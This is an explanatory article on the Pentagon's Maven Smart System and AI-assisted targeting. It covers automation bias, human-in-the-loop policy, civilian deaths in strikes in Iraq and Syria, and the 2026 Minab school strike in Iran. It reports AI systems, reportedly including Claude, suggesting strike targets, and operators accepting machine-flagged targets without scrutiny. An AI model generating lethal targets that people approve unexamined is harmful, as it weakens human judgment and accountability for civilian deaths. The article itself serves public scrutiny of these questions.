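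CSIS is more confident that Maven Smart System can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", partly because users can review the labels AI puts on objects. But users who can check the labels may not check them carefully. Manson told GZERO Media about an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. She thinks the ability to verify is eroding, which would leave more room for automation bias.

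However, Probasco found that operators switched off algorithms when they noticed a drop in accuracy, which is evidence that they were still using their judgment.

These are anecdotes, and better evidence should exist. Manson told Tech Policy Press that people had told her the system tags every piece of data, so that investigators could trace what happened. That would partly answer the question about records that Whitworth once asked Cukor. The same logs could presumably show how long people spent on each decision and how many sources they consulted. Manson argues that the military would have to share such information before outsiders could tell whether it vets its targets adequately.

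### Is Maven a weapon?

Whitworth called Maven an aid to decisions. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, agreed wholeheartedly that Maven was a weapons system, according to Kraus. Donahue expected that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated."

Donahue's description fits what the platform can do. CSIS describes public Pentagon demonstrations in which a user selects a target that AI has detected, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one program. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary who launched Maven, told Manson that he had always wanted AI for the sake of autonomy. He described one form, "autonomy at rest", as a system that identifies targets and pairs them with weapons.

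Whitworth's description is also defensible. Maven Smart System does not fire anything, and a person still has to approve the strike. Commanders also direct strikes with maps and radios, which nobody calls weapons, although those tools do not suggest targets as Maven does.

Labeling Maven a weapon could affect training. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that aircrews need a specific qualification to use one type of cruise missile. If Maven is a weapon, the people who choose targets with it should presumably have to qualify too.

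The Pentagon last rewrote its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, in 2023. The directive requires these systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Military leaders often promise that a human will always be in the loop, but Manson pointed out to Tech Policy Press that this promise is not in the policy. She told Bateman that the wording is vague and implies supervision rather than human decision-making.

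The wording is vague so that it can fit different situations. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that since the 1980s the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems have been able to engage incoming missiles automatically once their operators switch that mode on. A crew with seconds to stop a missile cannot deliberate like a staff planning a strike in a city, so a single fixed rule would suit one of them badly. But the word "appropriate" also leaves the Pentagon to decide how much judgment is enough.

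People were already making fewer of the decisions when Manson watched the Maven team at work in 2023 and 2024. The team counted six points in its decision cycle where a human was involved. Manson told Tech Policy Press that with Maven Smart System, computers were replacing people at three of these points, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. A person still made the final decision to strike, as Whitworth wanted. His principle covers that decision but gives much less guidance on how many earlier ones a machine can take over before the commander is approving a choice that nobody else has really examined.

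## The war with Iran and the test of human accountability (2026)

Whitworth retired from NGA in November 2025 and has since become president of Satellogic, a satellite imagery company. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attack hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with help from Maven Smart System. That is about one target every 86 seconds. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces by the 38th day.

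Two strikes test Whitworth's claim that a commander remains accountable. One killed a student in Iraq in 2024, and the other hit a school in Iran on the first day of the war.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three people at a US base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify the targets. One missile or bomb hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away.

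The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian death from that night. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with *The Independent*, identified the victim as al-Rawi. His family received a letter of condolence that the Air Force chief of staff had signed almost a year after the strike. The letter did not explain what had happened or what would follow. His brother said the family received no compensation from the US military.

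When the reporters asked whether AI had caused the error, a military spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson also said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. If nobody can match a strike to the list of AI-assisted ones, finding no sign of AI proves very little. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found that they examine whether a strike hurt civilians but not what technology helped choose the target.

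This is close to what worried Whitworth when he asked Cukor about records after a "bad drop". If Maven Smart System logs as much as Manson's sources told her, the people answering for al-Rawi's death either could not access the logs or did not check them.

AI may have had nothing to do with the mistake. A model could have flagged the car correctly, and the crew could then have failed to notice a young man beside it. The military also admitted the death, which in many cases it does not do. But a commander who cannot find out how a target was chosen cannot give a full account of the strike, even if willing to take responsibility for it.

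AI's part is clearer in an older case. In October 2019, US special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it, according to Shabibi (2026) in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The attack killed two men on their way home from work at an olive press. A third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected his claim that the attack had harmed civilians.

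If Shabibi's account is right, the software found a real vehicle and a person made the decision, as Whitworth would want. The failure was in working out who was inside the vehicle, which came between those two steps.

Shabibi also finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), his companion analysis of early AI targeting in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased when the technology arrived. The timing alone does not show that AI caused the increase, because more strikes or looser rules could also have caused it. But the increase is evidence against the claim that better detection will by itself protect civilians.

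### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, occupied a building that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. A fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers came down, and the school got three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, notes that all this was visible in commercial satellite images.

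Three missiles hit the school compound during morning lessons on 28 February. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, but the second missile hit that room.

Counts of the dead differ, partly because they cover different groups. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. Just Security gives a count of at least 165 pupils, teachers and parents. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator writing to the defense secretary, put the toll at more than 150 civilians, most of them children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, gives an estimate of 120 children.

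According to the *Los Angeles Times*, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not linked to MIDB, the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and Congress's auditors reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

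CNN's sources gave a different account in July. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry repeated warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was years out of date and needed rechecking. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

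Both accounts can be true. The analyst's note was about this building, and by both accounts it was never added to the target database. The warnings CNN described seem to have been about the age of the data in general. If so, the commanders knew they were relying on old records but not that they were aiming at a school.

Several other checks could have caught the mistake:

- **Target development.** The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had coded the building as military. CENTCOM officers reportedly produced coordinates from that code without comparing it with current images.
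- **Vetting.** A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping this optional check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it.
- **The last review.** People normally look over fixed targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can send anything odd for a computer vision comparison of old and new images. Former officials could not tell whether that happened, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
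- **Collateral damage estimation.** An analyst who believed the building was an empty military facility would have predicted few civilian deaths. The *New York Times* reported that the imagery was seven years old. If the analyst used the same imagery for this estimate, it was far beyond the 90-day limit in the military's 2015 rules.

The no-strike list should have been another safeguard. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, said a key question was whether the school was on that list. It may not have been, because staff start the list from database codes and this building had the code of a military site. One wrong entry could therefore have made the school a target and kept it off the no-strike list. The final comparison of targets with the list would then have found no conflict.

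Military Times reported that lawmakers asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the target. According to Kaine, people had done so repeatedly, and the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Each reviewer presumably relied on much the same record.

### What part did AI play?

Nobody has publicly shown that AI chose the school. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gathered the intelligence and built the target list over many years. They said the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while a fixed base would have come from the existing list. The wrong entry was also older than the language models in Maven Smart System.

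Other reports describe a larger role for AI in the campaign as a whole. The Decoder, citing earlier reporting, writes that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven Smart System, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents. Neither account establishes what the software did with the Minab record.

Just Security raises a possibility between these two. If Maven Smart System took in the old DIA code without checking it, AI did not create the error but "may have laundered it into the strike package". Officials told reporters that an AI error was unlikely. Still, a ranked list on a modern screen could make an outdated entry look better supported than it was, and to rule that out, investigators would need to see what the screen showed.

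Gizmodo, citing the *New York Times*, reported that investigators were also looking at how NGA might have been involved. This was a line of inquiry, not a finding, and it concerned the agency rather than its former director. DIA oversees both the target database and its replacement.

### Old data, lost skills and too little time

Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who was Maven's first director, told the *Los Angeles Times* that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He blamed the military's treatment of targeting as a profession, which he said had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could barely find people for the work. Following one suspect's car for hours, as in Kabul, takes different skills from keeping records on thousands of buildings in a country that might one day be an enemy.

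Shanahan does not think software removes the need for those people. He told Albergotti that people might rely too heavily on the machine's output and cut short their own review.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, develops that worry into a legal argument. Besides automation bias, it notes that people often cannot see how software reached its answer, so a commander may apply the law carefully to false information. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds that such systems amplify existing failures, a problem overlooked by asking only whether AI mistook the school for a base.

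The CNN account of Minab does not fit automation bias very well. If CNN's sources are right, the software warned people about the data, and they overrode the warning and trusted an old human judgment in the database.

Which precautions count as feasible depends partly on how much time an attacker has. Human Rights Watch's stronger argument is that a military that chooses a faster method cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse. That applies well to Minab, because the school had been there for about a decade and the United States helped choose the day of the attack.

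Reviewing thousands of records properly takes time, and an attacker who delays may lose surprise. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes. But a quick check for obvious errors would have taken much less time than a full update. At an assumed ten minutes per target, 20 people could have compared 1,000 targets with recent images and public maps in a little over eight hours. Reuters found the school in an Iranian business listing.

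The law is less clear about who should answer for the failure. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the school was not collateral damage, because the military aimed at it directly. But a war crime normally requires intent, and there is no public evidence that anyone meant to hit a school. According to Just Security, a court-martial for dereliction of duty is more realistic, because prosecutors would only have to show that someone knew or should have known of a duty and culpably failed to perform it. CNN's later report about the warnings would strengthen that case against a commander who chose to ignore them.

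### Could AI have saved the school?

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software could have compared old and new images or searched the internet for the address. Some targeting experts made a similar argument to the *Los Angeles Times* and suggested automatic checks against services such as Google Maps that would send any mismatch to a person.

The Pentagon also attributes its problem partly to poorly connected tools. Its AI chief, Stanley (2026), told the House Armed Services Committee in May that AI can search large datasets faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone. He added that the best models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow" of slides and separate screens.

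Such a check seems well worth having, since a mismatch between a military code and a school on a public map is easy to detect. But an analyst had already detected the change at Minab in 2019, and that did not help. Another automatic alert would only have added to the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed. To protect a school, the software would have to hold the target back until a named person had examined the mismatch and recorded a reason for releasing it. Commanders would have to accept that this would delay some strikes.

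Human Rights Watch wants governments to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until they have rules that ensure meaningful human control. A ban on AI-generated targets would not have removed a school that people had put on the target list years earlier. Depending on how governments read the word "basis", the ban might also discourage tools that only look for mistakes. Lawfare takes a middle position, arguing that AI can spread bad data quickly, but that the military already has the tools to use it responsibly and reduce civilian harm, and lacks the institutional commitment to do so.

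### The people who were meant to prevent it

The Pentagon had set up a programme to address this kind of failure. After the Kabul strike of 2021, it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and assigned about 200 people to the work. Their job was to map where civilians lived before an attack, keep the no-strike list up to date and study mistakes afterwards.

Most of those jobs disappeared in 2025 under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who made "lethality" a priority. Former staff told ProPublica that about 90 percent of the effort was gone. CENTCOM's team of ten shrank to one person, though the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign.

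Critics had argued that the laws of war and the targeting process already protected civilians, and that more oversight would make commanders hesitate. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, also doubted that a system designed for counterinsurgency would work in a war with a power such as China, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The pace of the Iran campaign gives his point some support, because ten people could not have examined 13,000 targets closely.

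Former staff believe they could have made a difference because they would have started mapping civilian areas months before the war. They have an interest in saying so, and the wrong entry went uncorrected in the years when the programme was fully staffed. But nobody was preparing a first-day strike list for Iran with the same urgency at that time. A school beside a naval base is the kind of place a team mapping civilian areas would look at early.

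### An investigation without a public answer

Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated that US forces had hit the school, Cohen reported. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from DIA, review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike and said that the Pentagon was "in damage control". A US official told CNN that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, was meant to replace the third stage.

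That general submitted a report in April. In May the head of CENTCOM said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In mid-July CENTCOM still held the report, and a defense official said the investigation was continuing. The official explanation for the delay was that the failures went back years and involved many layers. That is plausible, but CENTCOM had also let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, while other commanders who could have used the lessons were still launching strikes on Iran.

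President Trump had first blamed Iran. Asked in July whether he would release the findings, he said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." About two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account. Kaine also asked why no one had heeded the analyst's concerns, and who still had to approve the report.

The delay bears directly on Whitworth's position. Someone with the legal authority approved the target, so a human was formally accountable. But for at least four and a half months, the public and most of Congress could not learn who had seen the warnings or why they had gone ahead.

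### What Congress has considered

Republican representative Rob Wittman told NOTUS he was confident that a human is in the loop during strikes (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*). But witnesses before the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September warned that human approval might not amount to control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university. None was a serving Pentagon official who could have described how reviewers work.

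One witness, Steven Feldstein of Carnegie, later told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His criticism would apply even if all 13,000 targets had been lawful, because hitting them quickly did not end the war. Iran was still attacking US forces in late November.

The Pentagon and other governments are preparing for weapons with more autonomy. In April, Hegseth announced a planned command for autonomous warfare, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. In November, countries at a UN conference agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons but did not decide whether the rules would be binding, The Science Diplomat reported.

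In July, three House members from both parties introduced a bill that would require human oversight or approval of any intentionally lethal use of AI-enabled weapons. Commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This check could catch a model's error, such as mistaking a bus for a launcher. It probably would not have helped in Minab, where people had put the school on the target list and the obvious non-AI source was the database that listed it as a military building.
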